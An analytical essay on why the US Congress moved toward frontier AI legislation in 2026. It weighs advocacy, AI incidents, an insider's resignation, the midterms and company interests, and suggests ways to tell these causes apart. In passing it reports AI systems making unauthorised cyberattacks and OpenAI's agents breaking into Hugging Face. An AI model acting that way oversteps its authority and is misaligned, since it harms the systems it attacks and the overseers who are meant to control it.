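| Years of advocacy | Why sponsors, drafts and ideas were ready | Why so much happened in 2026 and not in 2024 |
| AI incidents | Letters and bills in July and August | Why Republican leaders still refused a vote |
| Insiders' warnings | Why dozens of members spoke up in one week of September | Bills and drafts from June and July |
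| The election | Promises by candidates for Senate leader in November | Almost everything before the campaign |
| Company interests | Why some developers support certain rules | Proposals to ban what those developers are trying to build |

Congress was working on AI well before the summer. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats in June as already split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September therefore cannot have started the legislative effort, though it greatly increased attention to it.

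Advocacy probably had the most effect on what the bills contained. ControlAI has campaigned against superintelligence and its precursors since before Sanders and Casar wrote their bill, which has the same structure. This suggests influence, but the sponsors could have got the idea from scientists or other campaigns. AI incidents also gave legislators something concrete to respond to. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) makes a similar connection, citing unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems that raised fears of AI escaping human control.

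The Republicans who refused a vote in September lost their majorities in November without having changed their minds. A party that was keener to regulate now controls the legislative calendar. Most voters cared more about other issues, so people who want AI rules may have benefited from anger about prices and the Iran war. The contest for Senate leader gave the candidates another reason to make promises. Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, reports that AI regulation is a key part of Van Hollen's campaign. Hickenlooper was open about the electoral motive, calling the next two years an "audition" for Democrats before the presidential election.

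The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, may be changing after the election. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, two weeks after the vote, Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep state laws that were more protective. Democrats had promoted Lieu, who opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling, the day before. Broadband Breakfast notes that the new bill text had not been published, so Obernolte may not have agreed.

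Critics think company interests explain much of the alarm. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that issue warnings. If so, the advocates are less independent than they look, and legislators should give less weight to some of the repeated warnings. But Anthropic's commercial interests do not easily explain a bill that would pause its main business, and they cannot explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

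The most plausible account combines these causes. Advocates prepared ideas and sponsors, the incidents and warnings made the subject urgent, and the election gave power to people who wanted to act. Nobody has the evidence to say how much each contributed.

### Evidence that would separate them

Dated drafts of the Kill Switch Act would show what the sponsors had written before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Researchers could also ask the staffers who wrote the bill what prompted each clause, without naming any campaign. Offices may not share drafts while a bill is active, but they might once it has passed or expired.

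Researchers could count how many members of Congress mentioned loss of control or extinction in each week of 2026. The break-in disclosure, Coxon's resignation and the election were seven or eight weeks apart, so any jumps they caused should show up separately. A steady rise that began before July would suggest a slower cause, such as advocacy or AI's growing abilities.

ControlAI could provide better evidence from its own records. Researchers could compare reactions to the July break-in from congressional offices that ControlAI had already briefed and similar offices that it had not. If the briefed offices proposed more specific measures, the briefings probably helped them understand the break-in. Offices that accept briefings may be more interested to begin with, so ControlAI should choose at random which offices to invite in its next round.

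Another test is to compare countries. Legislators everywhere could read about the break-in and Coxon's resignation, but only Americans voted in the midterms, and few countries have a campaign as active as ControlAI's. If parliaments in countries without such a campaign proposed kill switches and bans just as quickly, the incidents would deserve more of the credit.

Congress will provide a further test in 2027. If the new leaders schedule a vote on frontier AI within a few months, without another serious incident, the vote probably depended on the change of majority. If they delay until AI agents cause more damage, advocates should spend more of their effort preparing for the next incident.
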